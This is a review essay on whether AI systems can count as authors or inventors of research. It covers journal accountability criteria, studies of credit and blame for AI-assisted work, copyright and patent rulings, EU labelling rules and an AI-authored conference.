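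If the researcher asked the agent to approve the final version, it would almost certainly say yes. Resnik and colleagues would not count this as approval, because they think valid consent requires an autonomous moral agent who makes informed choices based on their own values. The agent's approval would also give the editor very little information. Journals want every author's approval, so a human co-author who refuses can hold up a paper. If the agent objected, the researcher could reword the request or start a new session, and the editor would never know.

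Accountability is less clear-cut, because the agent could do some of what it involves. Suppose a reader asks why one analysis left out certain patients. If the researcher has kept the agent's records, the agent could probably find the step and explain it, perhaps better than a person who did the work two years ago. In the *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (2023), a group of journal editors allow that AI may be able to give an account of how an article came about, but say that it lacks moral responsibility. The ICMJE also requires authors to agree in advance to make sure that questions get an answer. The agent could respond only if somebody restarted it, and its maker may have withdrawn the model by then.

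### The accountability argument

The main argument against AI authorship has the following steps:

1. An author must answer for the published work.
2. Answering for it means being open to questions about it, to demands for correction, and to sanctions if the work was careless or fraudulent.
3. Present AI systems are not open to all of these.
4. So present AI systems cannot be authors.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so the dispute is about the premises. The first can seem odd because in everyday speech an author is whoever wrote the text. In an essay for American Scientist (2024), Robert Pennock, a philosopher of science and one of the review's three authors, argues that a scientific paper reports evidence for a discovery and that writing the report is not the core of the research, so authorship in science is closer to authorising than to writing. Scientists who put their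 names to a paper endorse it, which means they have checked the protocols, data and calculations and will stand by them. Like Smith, Pennock uses the example of a cheque, and he compares researchers who fabricate data to forgers whose cheques have bounced.

If Pennock is right, a model that wrote every word of a paper would be no closer to being its author. He thinks researchers should list AI systems as specialised equipment, the way film credits list Panavision cameras.

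Pennock supports the third premise by distinguishing two senses of "responsible". Brake failure can be responsible for a crash, in the sense of causing it, but only someone such as the mechanic can be to blame. Resnik and colleagues give the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but is not morally responsible for it, because a child of that age cannot yet act on moral principles, though a parent who failed to supervise the child may be. Resnik and colleagues think AI agents are like the child in this respect. In their view, moral choice requires understanding one's duty and having an inner motive to act on it, and they see too little evidence that current systems have the necessary properties, such as consciousness, self-awareness, a personal history and emotions like guilt.

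They acknowledge that this is controversial and that some philosophers set a lower bar. They accept that future systems might qualify, but say this is no reason to treat present ones as moral agents, just as an eight-year-old cannot vote because they will be an adult in ten years.

Resnik and colleagues also conclude that nobody should call these systems scientists, although companies such as Google have encouraged it. In their view, science is a social activity among people who share values such as honesty and rigour, and an AI system cannot be a trustworthy member of that community. This conclusion seems less secure than the one about authorship. Pennock himself notes that a "computer" used to be a person who did calculations, until machines took over both the work and the name. The meaning of "scientist" could change in the same way without changing who is accountable for a paper.

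Another worry is that the argument merely reserves the word "author" for people. The *Editors' statement* concedes that it may look like "sheer stipulation". Moruzzi (2026), in *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship*, gives the best answer, although she writes about copyright law, not journals. She argues that the rule that authors must be human stands in for the capacities to act on intentions, control the result and express something to others. She cites Michel Foucault's historical claim that texts acquired real authors when those authors became liable to punishment. If Moruzzi is right, the rule has a reason behind it, but that reason could stop excluding machines if they gained these capacities.

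### Authors who cannot answer

Journals already publish papers by dead authors, who cannot answer for the work. In *Perish and publish*, Jung, Boutros and colleagues (2022) searched 2.6 million biomedical papers for acknowledgements that mentioned an author's death. They identified 1,439 dead authors, who had published 5,477 papers posthumously. One person had more than 165 posthumous papers. Of the 3,955 papers with a known submission date, 53% were submitted after the author died, so that author could not have approved the submitted version.

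Jung and colleagues point out that the ICMJE criteria, read strictly, exclude every dead author, since the dead cannot help investigate a problem with the paper. In practice, journals allow dead authors. The BMJ's journals ask for a dagger beside the name and a footnote giving the date of death. In one case, COPE suggested that the next of kin or executor could verify the dead author's conflict-of-interest statement, and in another it said that the surviving author was still accountable. GEUS Bulletin acknowledges in its *Posthumous publication* policy that a dead co-author cannot take responsibility, but adds that refusing such papers may deny people authorship they had earned.

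This weakens the first premise, because it shows that journals will name an author who cannot answer for a paper if the contribution was real and someone living can answer for it. Defenders of the premise can reply that the dead author was once able to accept responsibility and would have done so. *Should the deceased be listed as authors?* similarly argues that the more a person took part in the research and writing before dying, the stronger the case for including them. That argument suits someone who died while the paper was in revision, but it works badly for most of those 165 papers. A better reply is that leaving out a dead colleague wrongs someone who had a reputation and perhaps a family who cares about it, whereas there is no good evidence that leaving out a current AI system wrongs it.

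Levy describes large medical collaborations in which a data analyst may barely understand the hypothesis, and in which no one, not even the lead author, grasps both the overall argument and how each part supports it. Many human authors therefore cannot vouch for their papers. Levy argues that the ICMJE's accountability criterion fails on either reading. If authors must personally answer for the accuracy of the whole paper, too few people qualify. If they need only be able to set up procedures for checking it, a research coordinator with no part in the study would do that better.

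The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. The ICMJE requires authors to meet all of its criteria, so a coordinator who contributed nothing to the research would fail the contribution criterion, however good they were at arranging checks. The lighter reading of the accountability criterion is also close to what the committee meant when it added that criterion in 2013.

Levy sets out three ways forward. Journals could drop accountability as a criterion, in which case Levy thinks they may have to recognise AI systems as authors now. They could enforce it strictly and move many human authors to a lesser category, "authorship-lite". Or they could hold each author accountable only for their own contribution, which would change current practice least and still exclude AI. An analyst on a paper with 300 authors can be wrong about most of it and still explain her own part, correct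 it, and lose her job if she made it up. In large collaborations, then, not every author can vouch for the whole paper, but the argument against AI authors doesn't require that.

A named author need not be a real person. In the 1930s a group of mostly French mathematicians began writing textbooks under the name Nicolas Bourbaki, an invented mathematician, and kept their membership secret. Nobody could question Bourbaki in person, but readers who found a mistake could write to the publisher, and the members could correct it in the next edition. The name worked because it stood for the people who had written the books. An AI product's name on a byline would not stand for the people who did the work, because the engineers who built the model did not run the researcher's analyses and have probably never heard of the paper.

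Companies are the hardest case for Resnik and colleagues' version of the argument. A carmaker can recall a faulty car and pay damages even if the engineers who designed it have all left. The company is not conscious and feels no guilt, yet courts, regulators and customers hold it to account. OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its paper on the Erdős conjecture. Lance Fortnow, the computer scientist who wrote the Computational Complexity post, compares this with the paper that announced the Higgs boson, which had "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line and nearly three thousand names at the end. He thinks OpenAI should list everyone who worked on the model if it publishes the paper, with a corresponding author to deal with legal matters. But he would treat a model as a tool once its maker has released it, so an outside mathematician who used it would not have to make OpenAI a co-author.

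Resnik and colleagues consider a related objection, that the law may soon give AI systems a status like that of corporations. They reply that a legal practice is not necessarily an ethical one, and that American corporations have had legal rights for more than 130 years but still cannot be inventors on a patent. This is a fair warning against expecting quick legal change, but it does not show that answering for a piece of work requires a conscience, and the carmaker example suggests otherwise.

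Still, the carmaker's accountability does not make the car accountable. When the brakes fail, investigators examine them and then question the manufacturer. Similarly, an AI company might answer for a paper that its model produced. That is plausible for OpenAI's own mathematics, but much less so for the paper in the invented example, because AI companies usually disclaim responsibility for the accuracy of work that customers do with their products.

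### Moral responsibility or institutional answerability?

Separating moral responsibility from institutional answerability makes these cases easier to sort out. A person is morally responsible for an act if they deserve praise or blame for it, which on most accounts depends on what they understood and intended. Institutional answerability is a practical arrangement in which a journal, university or court can identify a party, question it, require it to put things right, and impose a penalty it has reason to avoid.

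Authorship rules depend on authors being answerable to an institution. Editors need an address to write to and an institution that will investigate if the author does not reply. They have never tested whether an author has moral emotions, and they would not reject a paper because its author felt no guilt. Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, comes to much the same conclusion after a quarter of a century editing the journal *Bioethics*. He says that journals need a guarantor, a real person they can identify and punish, who vouches for the paper's claims and references and faces professional consequences if any turn out to be false. He does not think it matters who or what composed the text.

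Moral responsibility still explains why people resent fraud and why a penalty can be fair. But if journals exclude AI because it lacks moral responsibility, their rule depends on the nature of consciousness, which no editor can settle. The institutional version of the argument needs only facts that anyone can check. An AI agent has no employer that could discipline it, no career that a retraction could damage and no money to pay a fine. Its maker can modify or delete it, but journals have no say in that.

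The institutional version has a weakness, because a legislature could make AI agents legal persons, with bank accounts and registered addresses, and they would then look formally answerable. Resnik and colleagues expect companies that sell or use agents to welcome this, because it would let them shift their liability to the agents. A journal that accepted such an agent as guarantor could find itself fining an agent with no money. The test should therefore be whether a penalty would change anyone's conduct, and for now that means a penalty on people or on the organisations they run.

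### Arguments for naming AI as an author

One argument for listing AI systems as authors is that leaving them out makes the scientific record false. Ryan (2026), in *The author as reporter of research advancing AI output*, says that scholars who submit AI-generated text under their own names make a false or very misleading claim, even if they are open about the source, because they did not do the research. *AICID* (2026), which proposes identifiers for AI systems, criticizes databases for having no way to tell AI-generated papers from others. *Project Rachel* (2025) places AI authorship in the same history as ghost authorship.

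Resnik and colleagues reject the comparison with ghost authors because it assumes that an AI system has the same rights and responsibilities as a person. That deals with any claim made on the system's behalf, but readers also have an interest in knowing who or what shaped a paper. *Neurology* began naming paid writers for this reason, not because the writers deserved credit. An AI system that chose the hypothesis and framed the results has shaped the paper at least as much as a paid writer would. Disclosure can serve readers equally well if authors write it honestly and put it where readers will see it. Ryan proposes a new type of article, the Research-Discovery Report, in which a scholar takes credit for reporting what a model produced, supplies the prompts and other records, and checks what can easily be checked.

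A related argument is that under current rules some papers will have no legitimate author, because the AI did nearly everything and the people involved did too little. Resnik and colleagues answer that the people should do more, preferably from the start. If the work is already finished, they suggest that someone might audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation. This is good advice for improving a paper, but it is a rather artificial way to qualify for authorship, since the added work would not change where the ideas came from. They admit that it is less than ideal.

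Other writers separate credit from accountability. The philosophers Ryan Jenkins and Patrick Lin argued in 2023 that AI systems can be authors if their contribution is substantial. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) sets a fairly demanding standard for credit. The system must have produced the essential new hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof, and the central interpretation, and the discovery must have been unlikely without it. The paper treats legal responsibility separately. Schuklenk also separates the two, leaving funders and hiring committees to work out who deserves credit.

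Journals could in principle separate credit from accountability, since contributorship statements already record contributions without making everyone accountable for the whole paper. But committees rely on the published paper to find out who did what. If journals stop asking for that information, as Schuklenk would like, committees will have little evidence of it, and the human author will get the credit by default.

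One compromise would be to name the AI system as an author and have a human answer for the paper. Resnik and colleagues attribute a proposal like this to the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who thinks journals should care less about who or what produced a text than about who is responsible for it. They reply that rules on authorship have always been hard to enforce, and that this did not make ghost authorship acceptable. That is true, but it doesn't address the compromise, which is close to what journals already do for authors who have died.

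The compromise would ensure that someone is answerable for the work, but its main drawback is that it gives the human a co-author to blame. Authors under investigation were already blaming colleagues before 2013, and an AI co-author would be especially easy to blame because it cannot object. Readers might also take two names on the byline to mean that two parties had checked the work. A line beneath the authors' names stating what the system did would make its role just as visible without either problem.

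None of this settles who should get the credit. Yan, Glickman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Publishing*, describe a panel of journal editors who discussed AI on 2 August 2026 at the Joint Statistical Meetings, a large annual statistics conference. An audience member asked how to assign credit if a powerful system produces correct and creative research but cannot be a co-author. Lan Wang, a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics*, and Minge Xie, co-editor-in-chief of the *New England Journal of Statistics in Data Science*, acknowledged that AI may eventually supply a major share of a paper's intellectual content, and that present rules cannot accommodate this. The discussion favoured detailed disclosure of contributions but left credit, ownership and liability unresolved for papers to which people contribute comparatively little.

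Credit both rewards people and records where ideas came from, which is part of the difficulty. When an idea came from a model, the reward has no obvious recipient unless it goes to the company that made the model. The record still matters, because a committee that credits a researcher with a model's best idea will misjudge what that researcher can do.

Jun Yan, who edits the *Journal of Data Science*, told the same meeting that he would support an experimental journal with no restrictions on AI use. In the discussion that followed, participants suggested that such a journal might choose papers mainly for what they added to knowledge, with less concern for who wrote them. It would still need its own rules on credit and responsibility. According to the published account of the panel, OpenAI's Codex helped organise, draft and revise that account, and the six people on the byline take responsibility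 for the result.

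## Is a person who delegates the work to AI still its author?

The researcher in the invented example is the paper's sole author because no other person worked on it. On a human team, someone who just set the question, reran two analyses and edited a colleague's draft might get only an acknowledgment.

### The researcher and the four criteria

Setting the question might count as a substantial contribution, depending on the question. Someone who asks whether a particular blood-pressure drug slows kidney disease in people under 50 has chosen the patients, the treatment and the outcome, and much of the design follows, whereas someone who tells an agent to find something interesting in a hospital's records has chosen almost nothing. The ICMJE does not say how much a person must contribute for it to be "substantial". Rerunning two analyses is work on the data, but a technician who did only that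 would usually be named in the acknowledgements.

The researcher's editing is just as hard to classify. Correcting the agent's grammar would not count as critical review under the ICMJE criteria, but rewriting the agent's conclusion because the results don't support it would.

The researcher clearly approved the paper and can easily agree to be accountable for it, but keeping that promise is harder. On a team of six, an author who can't explain an analysis can ask the colleague who ran it, while this researcher has only the agent's records to consult.

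Under the ICMJE's criteria, a good question and a few hours of careful reading could be enough to make someone an author. The criteria apply to each person separately and don't require the authors, taken together, to have done most of the work. Before AI agents there was little reason to require this, because people did all the work.

### The senior-author analogy

Many authors delegate nearly as much of the work to other people. Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authorship Without Writing* that people who direct a language model can be authors for the same reason that senior researchers are authors of papers they did not write.

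One argument compares two invented professors. Smith asks Charlie, a postdoctoral researcher, to draft a paper, and gives him the basic thesis, a rough structure and some representative citations. She evaluates the draft and suggests improvements, which Charlie makes. She then checks the argument and references and adds her name as senior author. Jones does exactly the same with a language model instead of a postdoc, and submits the paper as its only author, with a statement of what the model did. The argument has two premises: Smith is an author, and if Smith is an author, so is Jones. Anyone who denies that Jones is an author must therefore reject at least one premise.

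Rejecting the first would mean that authors must write some of the text. Hurshman and colleagues reply that authorship in research is a technical notion, and that a writing requirement would remove thousands of people from the author lists of papers they helped to make. They cite a 2021 paper on COVID-19 vaccination, published in *Anaesthesia*, that had more than 15,000 co-authors. They accept that other fields differ. In law, readers generally assume that every author contributed some of the words.

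The second premise is easier to challenge. One objection is that Smith trains Charlie, whereas Jones trains nobody, and that if every professor worked like Jones, young researchers would lose jobs and teaching. Hurshman and colleagues treat this as a possible reason to discourage the practice, but not to deny that Jones is an author. They add that researchers at poorly funded institutions, who can't hire a postdoc, may gain from having an artificial one. Both replies seem right. A journal that wants to protect junior posts should say so openly, since defining authorship is a bad way to set employment policy.

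Hurshman and colleagues answer the objection that a model intends nothing by arguing, much as van Woudenberg and colleagues would, that Jones supplies the intention when she adopts the text as her own. Readers accept something similar whenever a politician delivers a speechwriter's words.

The analogy fails because Jones's AI cannot answer for the draft as Charlie can. Suppose a reader finds that a key citation does not support the claim attached to it. Smith or the editor can ask Charlie what he read and why he cited it. Charlie also had reason to be careful, because a fabricated source could end his career, and Smith trusts him partly because of that. He could also have refused to put his name to the paper. Jones has no colleague who can be questioned, disciplined or persuaded to object, so she has to take on Charlie's share of the accountability as well as her own.

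Hurshman and colleagues concede much of this. Jones, they say, probably has to check her manuscript more closely than Smith does, and may have to vouch for every part of it. They draw the surprising conclusion that a conscientious Jones may be "more authorial" than Smith. That fairly describes Jones at her best, but it makes her claim to authorship depend on checking that nobody else can see. By their own account, Smith becomes accountable by attaching her name. Doing so shows only that she has accepted the duty, and a careless Jones could accept it just as easily.

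Resnik and colleagues advise scientists to supervise an agent as if it were a graduate student who will make mistakes. However, they would give the agent's supervisor more responsibility than a student's supervisor has. They acknowledge that universities do not usually hold a senior scientist fully responsible for a student's misconduct, but they would hold the scientist responsible for an agent's because otherwise nobody would be.

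The analogy also fits the invented example less well than it seems to. Jones supplied the thesis, the structure and some of the sources, whereas the researcher supplied a question and the agent supplied the hypothesis. If Smith had asked Charlie for a paper on some question and he had come up with the idea, done the analyses and written the text, many colleagues would call her a gift author unless she then did much more.

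Hurshman and colleagues also point out that Smith appears last on her paper, with Charlie first, while Jones, who did the same work, appears to have done everything. They see this as a practical reason to put the model on the byline, although they don't commit to a policy. This is unfair, but a hiring committee could correct for it by reading a good statement of what each party did.

### Partial credit and full blame

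In a 2023 experiment by Niszczota and Conway, 402 American adults judged a researcher who delegated parts of a project to either a language model or a PhD student. They considered delegating to the model less morally acceptable, trusted the researcher who did so less with future projects and expected the work to be less accurate. Mirończuk (2026), who describes the study in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, notes that the participants learned nothing about how the researcher had checked the output.

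Porsdam Mann, Earp and others had already predicted a more specific pattern, the credit–blame asymmetry, in which people would be fully to blame for harmful work they produce with AI but get only part of the credit for good work. Producing something good with AI takes less effort and skill, so it earns less praise. Carelessness is enough to deserve blame whatever tool a person used, so the blame for something harmful stays the same.

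Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, using data from 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Each participant read one short story about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. The post contains useful information in some versions and harmful disinformation in others. Robin writes it by hand from information online, with a standard language model, or with a model trained further on Robin's own earlier writing. Participants then rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

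The table shows how average ratings changed when Robin used a standard model instead of writing the post by hand. Singapore is missing because a programming error spoiled its no-AI groups.

| Country | Credit for a useful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 18.5 points lower | 11.4 points higher |
| United States | 24.7 points lower | 5.5 points higher, not statistically significant |
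| China | 11.8 points lower | 3.1 points lower, not statistically significant |

Robin received less credit when using AI in all three countries, but blame stayed about the same in two and rose in Britain. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

Using the personalised model restored most of Robin's credit. In the three countries with a no-AI group, Robin's credit rating with this model was 4 to 7 points lower than for writing by hand, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. Participants who explained their ratings often said that the output drew on Robin's own past work. By the same logic, a scientist might keep more credit by using an agent trained on years of their own notebooks, though the experiment did not test this.

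Earp and colleagues found that people gave more blame than credit in every condition, including those in which Robin used no AI, so that gap is not itself an effect of AI. They also warn that credit and blame are on different scales. Robin skims the post in every version, which limits what the experiment shows about research. It shows how people judge a careless user, but not how much credit careful checking would restore.

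*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* gives a partial answer. In the study, 276 practising clinicians rated a fictional physician's skill from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.93 when the physician used no AI, 4.99 when the physician used AI to verify a decision, and 3.79 when AI was the main decision-making tool. The results suggest that professionals penalise even supervised use, but that doing one's own thinking before consulting the AI avoids a little over half of the penalty.

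Blame also depends on who seems to have acted. In vignettes from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI system told a person to make money, and the person chose to do it by hacking banks. Participants blamed the person far more than the AI (94 versus 25 on average). When the AI did the hacking at a person's request, they blamed the AI more. If an AI agent runs a faulty analysis and a researcher submits it, both have acted, and readers could focus their blame on either.

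Wording can influence that choice. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020) describes an experiment in which people assigned more responsibility to an image-making system when a story presented it as an artist with agency than when the story presented it as an artist's tool. Scientists who write that their "AI colleague" reached a conclusion may therefore be deflecting blame, even if they don't mean to.

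Giving scientists less credit for work they delegate to AI, while still blaming them for its errors, need not be a mistake. Praise for a discovery depends on what the scientist did, but a scientist can be blamed for a false report just for letting it through. The drawback is that nobody will earn much credit for a growing number of good results. Scientists will also have a reason not to disclose their use of AI.

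### What the author must be able to defend

Blaming the researcher makes sense only if the researcher could have caught the error. The editors on the panel that Yan and colleagues describe disagreed about letting AI generate ideas, but they agreed that authors must identify their own contribution and remain able to defend the research.

Mirończuk develops this requirement into what he calls authorial warrant, a person's capacity to understand, justify and defend the particular claims within their contribution. In practice, this means being able to reconstruct the reasoning behind a claim without offering the model's output as sufficient justification. Disclosure doesn't provide this, since an author can accurately report every use of a model and still not know why the main result is true.

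Mirończuk also distinguishes routine delegation from cognitive delegation. Formatting, language editing and mechanical searches for references are routine. Delegation becomes cognitive when the researcher relies on the output to decide which hypothesis, method, source or interpretation to adopt. Asking a model for possible references is routine if the author assesses each one and doesn't assume that the list is complete, but cognitive if the author relies on the output to decide which studies matter. Mirończuk permits cognitive delegation and doesn't require authors to be able to produce the result from scratch, but they must evaluate it in a way that suits the task.

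Applied to the invented example, his list of research functions looks like this:

| What the agent did | What the researcher should be able to explain | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed the hypothesis | Which assumptions it brings in, and whether this is still the researcher's question | Reconstructing the assumptions independently |
| Chose the methods | Why they suit the question | Preparing a defence that would satisfy a reviewer |
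| Wrote and ran the code | How the procedure works | Reading the code and testing it on reference data |
| Interpreted the results | Why this reading is better than the alternatives | Working through other interpretations |
| Gathered the literature | Why these sources matter | Opening every source cited |
| Drafted the text | What the wording commits the author to | Comparing the edited version with the original |

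Rerunning two analyses covers only part of one row. If the researcher used the agent's own code, it doesn't cover even that part well, because any mistake in the code will usually recur.

The hardest part may be finding out what the agent decided. According to a study by Kim and others, summarised in *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), AI may have little influence on the overall direction of a joint project but more on small decisions that users don't always recognise. For example, an agent might drop patients with no recorded weight from an analysis, and a researcher who never learns this cannot justify it. It would help if the agent listed its choices and somebody compared the list with the code.

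Mirończuk requires each contributor to hold warrant only for their own part, following one of the options Levy set out for large collaborations. This works when different people are responsible for different parts, but a single human author has nobody else to hold warrant for the rest and so must hold it for the entire paper. A solo researcher with an agent therefore faces a stricter standard than a member of a team of 300. That seems right, because the other 299 members can be asked about the parts that one member did not do.

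Computer-checked proofs are a harder case. A mathematician might publish a proof without following the argument, after an AI system found it and a proof-checking program verified it. Other mathematicians could rely on the theorem, and the one who published it could answer for it if checking were all that mattered. Mirończuk's standard also requires understanding, so it would probably not count this person as a responsible author until they had worked through the proof. Ryan's idea of an article that reports an AI discovery fits the case better.

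Warrant is also difficult to verify. An editor can't see it in a manuscript, and an author willing to hide the use of a model could falsely claim to understand everything in the paper. Mirończuk suggests live questioning without AI help, as in a thesis defence, though he acknowledges that nobody has tested whether such methods work or are fair. For a journal with thousands of submissions, the nearest substitute is the author's answers to reviewers' questions, but a model can write those too.

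### The AI guarantor and the moral crumple zone

Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026), in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, suggest that research teams appoint an "AI validation expert" or "AI guarantor" to take responsibility for the integrity of everything AI produced or assisted with. Rennie and others proposed a broader role in 1997, a guarantor who would answer for the whole project.

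They aim to close what they call a responsibility gap. They compare researchers who rely too much on agents with drivers who crashed a Tesla while using its driving assistance. The machine can't be accountable for an error, and a person wouldn't be fully responsible either if they lacked the training to check its work or if the results were too complicated for anyone to check.

A guarantor would help a team in which a clinician, a statistician and a laboratory scientist each assume that someone else has inspected the agent's code. But a specialist in language models who lacks expertise in the subject may catch an invented reference and miss an implausible dose. *Core principles of responsible generative AI usage in research* instead advises researchers to use models only where they themselves have enough expertise and information to evaluate the output. In the invented example, naming a guarantor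 adds nothing, because the only person available is the researcher who skipped three of the analyses.

A guarantor might also do little except take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this risk the "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the system and its maker. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots, suddenly flying by hand, lost control. Public attention focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them with little practice for such a moment.

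Researchers can usually delay or drop a paper, a choice those pilots did not have, so the comparison is a poor excuse for a professor who submits unchecked work to meet a deadline. It fits much better for a junior researcher whose laboratory head has bought an agent, expects a paper a month and has made that researcher the AI guarantor. *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review*, a 2026 paper on research ethics applications, argues that people can be held accountable only if they are in charge of the AI as well as "in the loop". To be in charge, a guarantor would need access to the agent's full records, paid time to examine them, and the power to stop a submission even if the laboratory head objects.

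Two members of that trio, Hosseini and Resnik, took what looks like a firmer line eight months later in a review with Pennock, arguing that using AI to conduct research without reviewing the output is reckless. American regulations allow a finding of research misconduct for recklessness, even without intent to deceive. The researchers recognise that such a case would be unprecedented, and that universities need guidance on the difference between reckless and merely negligent use.

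The two positions are compatible if researchers are blamed for deciding to publish. A researcher who could not have understood an agent's error is not to blame for the error, but is to blame for vouching for work they could not evaluate. An honest paper would say which parts nobody had checked. Few journals would accept such a paper, which probably gives researchers the right incentive.

### Copyright

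Authorship also has a legal meaning, and a person can be an author in one sense but not the other. American copyright protects the particular expression in a text or picture, but not the hypothesis or data. The person who chose the words therefore has the copyright claim, however little they contributed to the research.

The leading case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, arose from a 2019 application by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler to register copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by a system he called the Creativity Machine. He named the machine as sole author and himself only as owner, as the law firm Sterne Kessler explains. The US Copyright Office refused. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal because US copyright requires a human author, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

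The refusal leaves the appeals court's decision in place, but the Supreme Court itself has not ruled on the question, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* stresses. Nor did it say anything about works that people make with substantial help from AI, although IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler's Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026) reports that both sides of the wider debate had asked it to. In June, Greenberg and Ganir (2026) were still describing the appeals court's decision as intact in *Can AI Author Copyrightable Work?*

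The main American guidance on work that people and AI make together is Part 2 of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, which the Copyright Office published in January 2025. The Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give a user enough control over the output to be its author. Rewriting a prompt many times does not help, because the user is only asking for more versions to choose from. People can still claim authorship of what they wrote themselves if it remains recognisable in the output, of a creative arrangement of AI-generated material, and of their own creative changes to it. The Office judges each case separately, and it left open whether better tools might one day give users enough control.

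On this view, Professor Jones might be the scientific author of a paper but own very little of its text, because she wrote none of the words, and her thesis and suggestions for improvement are largely ideas and instructions. The researcher in the invented example might own the edits if they were creative enough, but not the agent's sentences. This is a problem for journals, because an author can't transfer rights that don't exist. The journal could still publish the paper, but might be unable to stop others in the United States from copying the agent's sentences.

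### Patents

Patent law treats the person who had the idea as the inventor, so it comes closer than copyright to what scientists mean by credit. Thaler tested patent law too, applying in many countries for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light and naming another of his AI systems, DABUS, as the inventor.

Thaler lost almost everywhere he tried to have his AI system, DABUS, recognized as an inventor. In 2022 the US appeals court for patent cases ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only natural persons can be inventors. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result in 2023. An Australian judge accepted DABUS in 2021, but a larger panel of the court overturned the decision the following year. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, without examining in depth whether the application deserved one. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court required a human inventor, but accepted a form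 that named Thaler and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention.

In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) told examiners to assess whether people who used AI systems and applied for patents in their own names had contributed significantly to the invention. Examiners were to use a test that courts had designed for joint human inventors. The Office withdrew this approach in November 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) applies the test only when several people are involved, and treats AI systems as instruments, like laboratory equipment or research databases. In March 2026, Garg and Chagoya Cortés still presented this as the Office's current position in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions (November 2025)*.

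The test is now conception, the traditional standard for every invention. A person must have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention, clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could build it without extensive research. The idea must be a specific solution, "not just a general goal or research plan".

Suppose the agent in the hypothetical example had found a new compound that protects the kidneys. The researcher had only a general goal when they set the question, but they could describe the compound exactly after reading the agent's report. The USPTO says that AI systems may "generate ideas" and remain tools of the human who conceived the invention, but it doesn't explain whether a person can conceive an invention by reading about it. If they can, almost anyone who understands an agent's output may qualify as an inventor, and if they can't, some valuable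 inventions have no inventor and no one can patent them. Examiners normally presume that the people named on an application are the true inventors, so the question is more likely to come up in court, when a competitor challenges a patent.

The old test would have dealt with this case more directly, since the researcher's contribution was arguably too small to be significant. The new test's advantage is that it depends on somebody having a complete and specific idea, which is fairly close to what Mirończuk requires of an author. The notebooks and messages that show when the inventor had that idea would also help an author who had to defend a paper.

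### Labels in the European Union

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations and professionals to disclose that AI generated or manipulated a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

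The European Commission (2026) adopted guidelines on these duties on 20 July. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, they define public interest broadly enough to include public health and scientific developments open to public debate, so a paper on the safety of a common drug could easily qualify. The review must be substantive. The exemption no longer applies if AI makes a material change after the reviewer has signed off, so an agent that rewrites the abstract after the researcher's final approval could bring back the duty to label the paper.

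Journals expect a human author to answer for the paper and also to declare the use of AI. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, a human who properly reviews the text and takes responsibility for it can publish it without a label. That rule suits newspapers, whose readers mostly want to know that somebody has checked the story. It would suit research less well, because other scientists need to know how a result was produced to repeat it, even if they trust the author.

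## Who has been credited when AI did most of the work?

Since 2025, researchers have published work in which an AI system did as much as the agent in the invented example, and sometimes far more. They have no standard way to credit the AI. Most have kept the byline for themselves and described the model's part in a note near the end of the paper, but one conference tried giving the byline to AI systems instead.

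### A conference that required AI authors

Agents4Science was a one-day online conference in October 2025, organised by James Zou of Stanford University and four colleagues. Its announcement, *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), called it the first venue where AI authorship was "not only allowed but required". The organisers argued that bans on AI authors give researchers a reason to hide or play down what AI did. They wanted a low-risk place to see what happens without such bans.

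The rules for Agents4Science made the agent "akin to a sole first author in a conventional paper". It had to do the coding, make the figures and write the paper. People could offer ideas, check the output and give feedback, as an adviser might, and had to document what they did. The organisers also welcomed papers with no human input.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three language models scored the other 253 from 1 to 6. A human expert then read the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, and the organisers accepted 48. All 48 had an AI model as first author, and 27% credited more than one model.

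The human authors also had to estimate AI's share of the work in developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing and interpreting the data, and writing the manuscript. For each of these four stages, they chose one of four options: people did at least 95% of the work, people did 50–95%, AI did 50–95%, or AI did at least 95%.

| Reported share of AI | Complete submissions | Accepted papers |
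|---|---|---|
| At least 95% at every stage | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| More than half at every stage | 56.7% | 55.3% |

The drop from 23.3% to 14.9% is weak evidence that better papers tended to involve more human work, though Bianchi and colleagues take it as a sign of this. If the organisers had accepted the most AI-driven papers at the same rate as the others, about 11 of the 48 accepted papers would have been of that kind. About seven were, and chance could explain the gap. The share of papers in which AI led at every stage barely changed.

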